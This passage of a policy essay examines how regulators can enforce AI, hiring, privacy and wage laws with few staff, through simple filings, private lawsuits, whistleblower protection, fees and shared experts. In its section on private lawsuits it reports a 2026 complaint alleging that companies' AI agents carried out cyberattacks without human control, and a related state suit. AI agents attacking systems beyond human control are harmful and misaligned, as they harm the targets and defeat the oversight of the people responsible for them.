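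Software that employers build themselves would not appear on any vendor's list. If the agency could randomly check only 1.25% of those employers a year, the expected penalty for lying would fall to $625, and the agency would need complaints or tips to find most of the false statements.

### Avoidance, empty paperwork and neglected duties

Companies adjust their behaviour to avoid crossing clear legal thresholds. Giles cites a study that found signs that air polluters in North Carolina were underreporting emissions to avoid higher fees and tighter controls. Another found that electricity companies had moved production from plants that had to report greenhouse gases to plants that did not. An employer could similarly divide itself into subsidiaries with 99 employees each, so the law should count employees across the whole corporate group.

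Thresholds for AI models also become outdated. If the computation needed to reach a given ability fell by two thirds each year, a threshold that just caught that ability today would miss it in two years, when models could reach it with a ninth of the computation. Giles suggests writing the next step into the rule. For example, if an agency finds more than five companies falsely claiming an exemption, the exemption ends for everyone. An AI law could lower its computation threshold on a fixed schedule unless the agency decided otherwise.

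This works only if legislators choose the right trigger. The EPA's renewable fuel rule would have required stricter records if the total area of farmland grew, and Giles concludes that this approach failed to protect the rule's climate goal.

Another objection is that companies will file meaningless paperwork, and the unticked boxes on New York's layoff forms support it. But Colorado had much better results when it required companies that handle hazardous waste to complete a factual yes-or-no checklist. The share of facilities that the government verified as fully compliant rose from 31% to 84%, though there was no comparison group, so other changes may have contributed. An official could verify a Colorado company's answers but not an employer's reasons for a layoff, which suggests that a filing duty is most useful when someone can show that an answer is false.

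The most troubling objection is that easily measured duties will crowd out more important ones. In 2014 the South Korean ferry Sewol sank with more than twice its permitted cargo, and over 300 people died. Inspectors checked for overloading by looking at how low the ship sat in the water. The operators could pass this check by removing ballast, the weight that kept the ship stable, so the inspection gave them a reason to make the ship more dangerous.

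A vendor of hiring software could keep every published impact ratio above 0.8 while its product rejected disabled applicants, whom New York City's calculation does not cover. None of the five design choices would prevent this. The agency could use the staff time it saved on filings to investigate harms that the filings don't measure, but its managers may find it easier to keep counting filings. Legislators could guard against that by reserving part of the agency's budget for these investigations.

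### Rules that require a plan

Some duties cannot be reduced to a form. In 2003, Cary Coglianese and David Lazer analysed what they called management-based regulation, in which a company must study its own risks, write a plan for controlling them and follow it. They thought this approach suited industries where companies differ too much for a single standard and the government cannot easily measure results. Food safety is a common example. California's SB 53 is similar in that large AI developers write the safety practices they must publish.

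A company knows its own models best and can update its plan without waiting for a new law, but an agency still has to judge whether the plan is any good.

The federal rule on bacteria in drinking water shows how a rule can be easy to check without measuring the result it is meant to achieve. Under the old version, a larger supplier broke the rule if more than 5% of its monthly samples tested positive for certain bacteria. Since 2016, exceeding 5% has only required the supplier to assess its own system. It breaks the rule if it skips the assessment or fails to make the repairs it chose. States reported almost no violations of the new requirement in fiscal year 2017, but this is weak evidence that the water had become cleaner.

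Legislators can make part of such a plan easy to check by requiring the AI developer to list each safety test with a date and a passing score, and requiring an executive to certify each result. A missing certificate would then be a breach, although specialists would still have to judge whether the tests were worth running. An office that oversees ten developers can make those judgments, but an agency that oversees 20,000 employers cannot, so simple filings are a better basis for rules on hiring software.

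### What software can check for an agency

Simple programs can do much of the routine checking if companies file in a standard format. They can find missing reports and impossible figures, recalculate an impact ratio and compare one company's filing with another's. The EPA's computers multiply the concentration of a pollutant by the volume of water released to calculate how much illegal pollution each facility has discharged.

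Some agencies use machine learning to find suspicious cases and choose inspection targets. In *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement*, a report to the Administrative Conference of the United States, Karanicolas (2024) describes two such tools at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets. One looks for company filings that resemble those linked to past misconduct. The other is meant to detect insider trading by comparing traders who made money with those who lost it.

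These tools learn from past cases, so they may miss new kinds of violation, and a new AI agency has few past cases to learn from. They also handle borderline cases badly. If staff cannot explain what the software did, a court may overturn the agency's decision as arbitrary. Companies may also learn what triggers an alert, perhaps from a contractor or former employee who sells the information. Adding randomness makes a system harder to game but also harder to explain. Karanicolas warns that human review is not always meaningful, so having a person approve each result does not always help.

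Few of these problems affect a program that checks whether a filing is late, since anyone can follow its steps. Rules based on clear facts and deadlines therefore let an agency automate more of its work without machine learning.

Marino and Lane propose a much more ambitious system for AI companies, in which a program called the Inspector would continually check an AI system against the law and another called the Mechanic would fix any violation. They cite estimates that complying with the EU AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some AI systems, so companies have a reason to want such tools. But nobody has yet built the whole system that Marino and Lane propose.

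Even a good Inspector would leave an agency with work to do. Suppose it checked 1,000 systems, of which 100 broke the law, and it caught 90% of the violations but wrongly flagged 5% of the lawful systems. It would flag 135 systems, and staff would have to find the 45 false alarms among them. It would also pass ten systems that broke the law. Marino and Lane consider missed violations especially serious, because nobody then repairs the system.

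Access is a further problem. If the company runs the Inspector, the agency has to trust the information the company puts in. If the agency runs it, the company may have good reasons to withhold some details, which will make the results less precise. Tests of the finished model also cannot establish some facts. Shen and colleagues point out that querying a model cannot show whether people consented to the use of their data, or whether the workers who labelled it received the pay the developer reported. If the developer makes a false statement about either, the agency will often find out only if those people complain.

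## Lawsuits, whistleblowers and fees as added enforcement capacity

A law can let people who know about a breach sue, as well as complain to an agency. This is called a private right of action, and it means that plaintiffs' lawyers do work the agency would otherwise have to pay for. Agencies can also get information from people who work for the companies they regulate, and collect fees from the companies themselves.

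### Workers who sue for the state

California's legislature passed the Private Attorneys General Act (PAGA) in 2003 because, it stated, staffing at the state's labour agencies had declined and was unlikely to keep up with the growth of the labour market. Locke Lord's *California Employers Rejoice* (2024) explains that an employee who has experienced a violation of the labour code can sue for civil penalties on behalf of themselves, their colleagues and the state. The employee has to notify the state first so that it can take over the case. If the employee wins, the employer also pays the employee's lawyers.

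The standard penalty is $100 per worker per pay period. An employer that issues faulty payslips to 200 workers every two weeks for a year could therefore owe 200 × 26 × $100, or $520,000. Many more lawyers would take the case for a share of that sum than for what a single worker lost.

Under California's Private Attorneys General Act (PAGA), workers originally kept 25% of the penalties and the state received the rest. By the early 2020s the state's share was roughly $200 million a year. Much of that money went unspent, though it could have gone to offices such as the state's wage-claim office, which had a growing backlog. PAGA produced cases and revenue without relying on agency staff, but it didn't require the state to hire more of them.

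Employers complained that the law encouraged lawsuits over trivial mistakes. The state criticized the plaintiffs' lawyers. Its reviewers graded 1,546 PAGA settlements from 2016 to 2018 and gave 75% of them a fail or a marginal pass for protecting workers and the state.

Business groups then put a repeal of PAGA on the November 2024 ballot. They had until 27 June to withdraw it, and DWT's *California Enacts PAGA Reform; November Repeal Initiative To Come Off Ballot* (2024) reports that this deadline prompted the legislature to pass a compromise with business and labour groups. The Bar Association of San Francisco's *PAGA 2.0* reports that the compromise kept the essence of the law but changed some of its most criticised parts.

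Workers now keep 35% of the penalties. According to Proskauer's *PAGA 2.0* (2024), a plaintiff must have experienced every violation in the lawsuit, whereas experiencing one used to be enough to sue over others. An employer that took all reasonable steps to comply before receiving a notice pays at most 15% of the penalty, and one that takes them within 60 days after the notice pays at most 30%. In the payslip example, these limits are $78,000 and $156,000. This is a better design than Colorado's 60-day correction period for AI violations, because an employer that waits for a notice still faces a penalty, with a cap twice as high as for one that acted earlier.

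### Biometric privacy in Illinois and Texas

Illinois and Texas both require companies to get people's consent before collecting fingerprints, face scans and similar data. Anyone affected can sue in Illinois, but only the attorney general can sue in Texas, so the two states offer a rough comparison of private and public enforcement.

| | Illinois | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | Anyone whose data a company collected unlawfully | The attorney general |
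| Amount | $1,000 for negligence, $5,000 for reckless or intentional violations | Up to $25,000 per violation |
| Number of cases | Well over a thousand | Very few, the first in 2022 |
| Settlement with Facebook's owner | $650 million (2021) | $1.4 billion (2024) |
| Settlement with Google | $100 million (2022) | $1.375 billion (2025), including other privacy claims |

Texas recovered more from the two largest defendants, but its law had been in force for over a decade before anyone used it in court. The state also hired private law firms to help with the Facebook case, so even public enforcement did not rely entirely on government lawyers. Illinois plaintiffs also sued many smaller companies, often employers that used fingerprint scanners to record working hours, while Texas employers using the same scanners faced much less legal risk.

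Private lawsuits seem to have changed what companies do. In November 2021, about eight months after a judge approved the Illinois settlement and before Texas had sued, Facebook announced that it would shut down its face recognition system and delete more than a billion face templates. Facebook cited regulatory uncertainty as one reason, so the settlement may not have been decisive. Google did not offer users in Illinois or Texas a feature that matched selfies with paintings, which suggests that even an unenforced law can deter some companies. No study has measured compliance in the two states on the same basis.

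The Illinois law also shows how private enforcement can create disproportionate liability. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that plaintiffs did not have to show actual harm, and in 2023 that every scan was a separate violation. The restaurant chain White Castle, which had about 9,500 current and former workers in the case, estimated it could owe more than $17 billion. In 2024 the legislature limited each person to one recovery. At $5,000 each, 9,500 workers could now claim at most $47.5 million.

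### Which wage laws reduced underpayment

Minimum wage laws provide better evidence on which penalties work, because American states have tried several kinds. The federal agency that enforces the minimum wage had about 1,000 investigators for 22.6 million workers in 1948, and about 1,100 for 135 million in 2014. Galvin's *Deterring “Wage Theft”* (2016) examined whether stronger state laws could make up for the shortage of federal investigators.

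Galvin estimated hourly pay from a large household survey by dividing weekly earnings by hours worked. In 2013, 16.9% of low-wage workers earned less than the legal minimum, and they lost 23% of their pay on average. He also scored every state's law on features such as damages, fines and the labour agency's powers. After he adjusted for differences in workers and local economies, the predicted chance of underpayment was 21.9% under the weakest laws and 13.2% under the strongest.

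States with strong laws may also have employers who are more willing to comply, so Galvin looked at what happened in 12 states that changed their laws between 2006 and 2013.

| Change in the law | States | Effect on underpayment |
|---|---|---|
| Employers owe three times the unpaid wages | 5 | Significant fall |
| Higher civil or criminal penalties | 3 | Fall, but not statistically significant |
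| Quicker process for small claims | 2 | No significant effect |
| Penalties for not paying after losing a case | 2 | No significant effect |

The lack of a significant effect in two or three states is weak evidence that a reform doesn't work. The result for triple damages is more convincing, because Ohio and Arizona introduced them in ballot measures that also raised the minimum wage. *Understanding Wage Theft* (Clemens and Strain, 2020) found strong evidence that raising the minimum wage increases underpayment, so the raises should have made a fall in underpayment harder to find.

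Ohio's experience also suggests that officials can undo the effect of a strong law. Underpayment fell after triple damages took effect in January 2007. Thirteen months later the governor told agencies to waive penalties, where appropriate, for first-time or isolated paperwork and procedural violations, and underpayment returned to roughly its old level.

An employer that must pay three times what it withheld still saves money on average by underpaying if its chance of having to pay is below one in three. The actual chance was probably much lower, since federal investigators reached only 0.5% of employers in 2012. Employers may have overestimated the risk, or triple damages may have made more workers and lawyers willing to bring a case, which would raise the actual risk. Galvin did not compare laws with and without a private right of action, so his results are more direct evidence for large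 payments to the people harmed than for private lawsuits.

### Weak claims, lawyers' fees and hidden harms

Critics argue that private enforcement rewards weak claims, because a company may settle to avoid the cost of a trial even if it did nothing wrong. This is a real problem where damages multiply quickly, as they did in Illinois. Legislators can reduce it by limiting each person to one recovery and lowering penalties for companies that made a serious effort to comply. It is better to include these limits from the start, because legislators are harder to persuade once a law has become unpopular.

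Another objection is that settlements mainly pay lawyers. In the Illinois case against Facebook, the lawyers received $97.5 million, or 15% of the settlement, and people who filed claims received about $400 each. That is a reasonable result for a breach that caused most of them no measurable loss. Deterrence depends more on how much the company pays than on who receives the money. But a lawyer can make a quick profit by settling a strong case for too little, and the poor grades for PAGA settlements suggest that this is common, so someone independent of both sides has to check the terms.

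The most important objection for AI is that people cannot sue over harms they do not know about. Workers in Illinois knew they were scanning their fingers, but rejected job applicants seldom know whether software ranked them. Even when people can notice a harm, those who suffer it most may not come forward. Galvin cites a study of overtime complaints in which only one industry ranked in the top ten for both complaints and estimated violations.

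A few people will work out anyway that software rejected them. Derek Mobley, who says that employers using Workday's software turned him down for more than 100 jobs, received one rejection in the middle of the night, less than an hour after applying. He sued Workday under existing discrimination laws, and in May 2025 a federal judge let his age discrimination claim go ahead on behalf of applicants across the country. The plaintiff in such a case can demand internal documents through the court, while New York City's consumer department may not have clear authority to demand them under the city's hiring law. A right to sue would therefore work much better alongside a public register of who uses which software.

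A private right of action is less useful for enforcing the duties of frontier developers. If a developer fails to report a dangerous incident that injured nobody, there may be no victim who can sue, and waiting until someone is injured would defeat the purpose of the rule.

### Private lawsuits under AI laws

Most AI laws so far leave enforcement to officials. California's SB 53 allows only the attorney general to seek penalties for breaches of developers' safety duties (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act states that it creates no private right of action (New York State Senate, *Senate Bill 8828*, 2026). Only the attorney general can enforce Texas's AI law.

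*New sheriff in town*, Darch's review of state enforcement, reports that most state laws on AI in health care also do not let people sue over violations. It notes an exception in California's law on companion chatbots, which allows such suits when a violation injures someone. Injured users are easier to identify than rejected applicants because they know which product they used.

People can sometimes sue over AI under older and more general laws. In November 2026, four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that the companies' AI agents carried out cyberattacks without human control, and asks the court to order changes. Private plaintiffs can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property.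 California's Supreme Court decided in 2023 that an organisation can count resources it diverted to deal with an unlawful practice as such a loss. The groups can sue on this basis, but they will have to prove those costs.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI in the same month over the attack on Hugging Face. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on unfair competition and nuisance law, and accuses the company of testing dangerous models without proper oversight. California's emergency office had already said that the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report. General laws can fill a gap like this, but a court has to decide what counts as unfair, which may take years. OpenAI has yet to answer most of these allegations in court.

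In the EU, anyone can complain to a market surveillance authority about a breach of the AI Act, but the Act does not give individuals a right to compensation. Approved consumer organisations can bring collective cases over breaches that harm consumers. From 9 December 2026, revised EU rules will make it easier to claim compensation for injuries and some other damage from defective software. Both kinds of claim would do little to enforce documentation requirements when a missing document has harmed nobody.

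### Protecting whistleblowers

Employees can reveal breaches that leave no trace outside the company, such as a skipped safety test. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing staff who work on critical safety risks for reporting a violation of the law or a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. These staff can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, their managers, or colleagues with authority to investigate.

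Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to each person who uses it, and share the reports with directors every quarter. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, which is the only private right of action in SB 53. If the employee shows that reporting contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. This is a strong protection because the developer holds most of the evidence about its own motives.

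The law leaves out many people who might know about a problem. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the law does not cover contractors or outside evaluators, although developers often use them for safety testing. It protects employees responsible for safety risks, but does not make clear who they are. Covered employees must judge whether a danger is large enough to meet the law's definition of a catastrophic risk, which is difficult for a new technology. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, so most of the deterrence has to come from the threat of a lawsuit by the employee.

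The EU's AI Office has a reporting channel that accepts anonymous tips and lets staff ask follow-up questions. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower protections have applied to reports of AI Act breaches. These protections are broader than SB 53's because they cover contractors and relatives as well as employees.

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR, which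 it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. The letter announcing the researchers' concerns said Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, but either way the dispute reveals a gap in SB 53. The law does not list outside evaluators among the recipients to whom employees can make protected disclosures. An employee who raises a concern with METR therefore has much weaker legal protection than one who raises it with the attorney general. If developers rely on outside evaluators to examine incidents, legislators should protect employees who speak to those evaluators, while still letting companies keep some information secret.

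### Paying for tips

Besides protecting whistleblowers, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects when their information leads to a case with sanctions above $1 million. By 2024 it had paid more than $2 billion. The US tax authority has a similar scheme for large cases.

Rewards appear to encourage people to report fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied frauds at large American companies. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. In health care, a federal law often lets whistleblowers collect a share of the money recovered. Health care differs in other ways too, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

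Whistleblower rewards also create work for the agencies that offer them. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year, more than half of them from two people. Tax whistleblowers often wait around ten years to be paid, because the authority must first finish the case and collect the tax. An AI agency that offered rewards without staff to sort and investigate tips could end up with a backlog and many disappointed informants.

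Neither SB 53 nor the EU AI Act offers whistleblowers a reward, and SB 53's fines are too small to fund a good one. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation would not exceed the SEC's threshold for rewards, and a 30% share would be only $300,000, which is not much for someone risking a career at a leading AI company. In the EU, even 10% of the maximum fine for a developer with €10 billion in turnover would be €30 million. Rewards therefore make more sense for the EU's rules than for California's, unless California raises its penalties.

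### Fees on the companies regulated

Fees can give an agency money that does not depend on the legislature's annual budget. The RAISE Act requires large frontier developers to pay the operating costs of New York's new AI office in proportional shares. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that these developers must also file a statement identifying themselves and renew it every two years. A developer that doesn't file can owe $1,000 a day.

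If the office costs $5 million a year and ten developers split the bill equally, each pays $500,000, or 0.1% of revenue for a company just above the law's $500 million threshold. A developer would gain nothing by refusing to pay, because the office can still claim the fee. The law does not specify how to calculate each developer's share, so the office will have to choose a formula, which developers may contest.

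The European Commission has already had this kind of dispute over the annual fees it charges large online platforms under the Digital Services Act. In September 2025 an EU court annulled the fee decisions for Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set out the method for calculating the fees in the wrong type of legal act, but it left the fees in place while the Commission fixed the problem. The fees cannot exceed 0.05% of a company's worldwide net income, so a platform that makes a loss pays nothing. A similar limit would be a poor choice for AI because an AI company can have huge revenue and still lose money.

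The AI Office's new power to recover costs is more limited than an annual fee because, as Orrick notes, it covers only established breaches. The office must therefore pay for each investigation up front, and it recovers nothing if it finds no breach or loses in court. If an investigation costs €2 million and the office expects to prove a breach in half of its cases, it will recover €1 million per case on average. Cost recovery helps, but it cannot pay for the first group of investigators, and it could tempt the office to choose easy cases.

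A fee that only covers processing costs may do little to change companies' behaviour. Illinois gave its labour department a quicker process for small wage claims and charged a $250 fee to cover its cost. Galvin found no significant effect of this reform on underpayment.

### Depending on the companies that pay

A regulator funded by fees may hesitate to upset the companies that pay them. The clearest example is the US Office of Thrift Supervision, which regulated savings banks and was funded mainly by fees from them. Its largest bank, Washington Mutual, supplied 12% to 15% of its revenue from 2003 to 2008. The bank failed in 2008, and a Senate investigation later found that the agency's examiners had identified more than 500 serious deficiencies there over five years, but that the agency had not forced the bank to fix them. Lenders could also switch regulators, which gave the agency another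 reason to be accommodating.

New York's office will have a similar concentration of payers. If ten developers share its costs equally, each supplies 10% of its budget. But a developer cannot easily switch to another regulator, because the law applies to any large developer whose frontier models operate in the state. The fees are also compulsory, unlike those a company pays to an auditor it has chosen. The danger is greater if developers can threaten to leave the state or can negotiate the budget.

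Since 1992, the Food and Drug Administration has negotiated agreements with drug companies in which they pay fees and it commits to review deadlines. The agency hired hundreds of reviewers and approved drugs much faster. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later, although the agency disputed their data. Fees for an AI regulator should come without promises about how quickly it will finish an investigation. The legislature should also set the total amount of the fees, so that developers can't bargain over the regulator's budget.

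### Sharing investigators and experts

State attorneys general can divide the work of a large case. Benesch's *Where AI Regulation Stands Today Part 2* (2026) describes how they coordinate investigations and share information, as they have long done over data breaches. Forty-four of them sent a joint letter to major AI companies about risks to children. A joint settlement can make a company change its practices nationwide, including in states where the attorney general's office has a single privacy lawyer.

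A state still has to lead each joint case, and if every state waits for another to do so, none gains any capacity. Joint cases also tend to use laws that most states have, such as bans on deceptive practices, because one state cannot enforce another's reporting deadline. Darch describes a Texas deception case against Pieces Technologies, whose software generates text for hospitals. The attorney general alleged that the company had exaggerated the software's accuracy. The company paid no penalty and did not admit liability, but it agreed to five years of obligations, including telling customers about the product's risks.

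The EU shares technical experts through a scientific panel of up to 60 independent specialists. They can alert the AI Office if they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a serious risk, and the office and national authorities can ask them for help. This should be especially useful to a small country that needs an expert for a few weeks a year. But the panel's members have other jobs, and national authorities may have to pay for their time. The experts can advise on whether a developer's tests were adequate, but an official still has to demand the documents, write the decision and defend it in court.

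### What the state still has to provide

Each of these methods takes some work or cost off the agency's ordinary budget and leaves other work with the state.

| Method | What it supplies | What the state still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Private lawsuits | Lawyers and investigation | Judges, clear duties, and a way for people to learn about breaches |
| Whistleblowers | Inside information | Staff who understand the tips, and protection against retaliation |
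| Fees | Steady income | A working hiring process and independence from the companies |
| Cost recovery | Repayment after a proven breach | Money to investigate first |
| Joint cases | Investigators from other states | A state willing to lead |
| Expert panels | Specialist advice | Officials who can turn advice into a case |

Whistleblowers depend most heavily on a capable agency. LawAI notes that California's emergency office lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour, and that the attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law. An employee could risk their career to report such a danger and find that neither office can act on it.

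Private lawsuits require the least work from an agency but the most from the courts. Suppose a state let job applicants sue over missing bias audits, and 1,000 of its 20,000 employers faced a case each year. If each case took a judge ten hours on average, the courts would need 10,000 hours, or about six full-time judges, plus clerks and courtrooms. Most cases would settle, but somebody should review those settlements too. Without extra judges, the cases would join the existing queue, and employers could delay paying for years, as many already do with wage claims in California.
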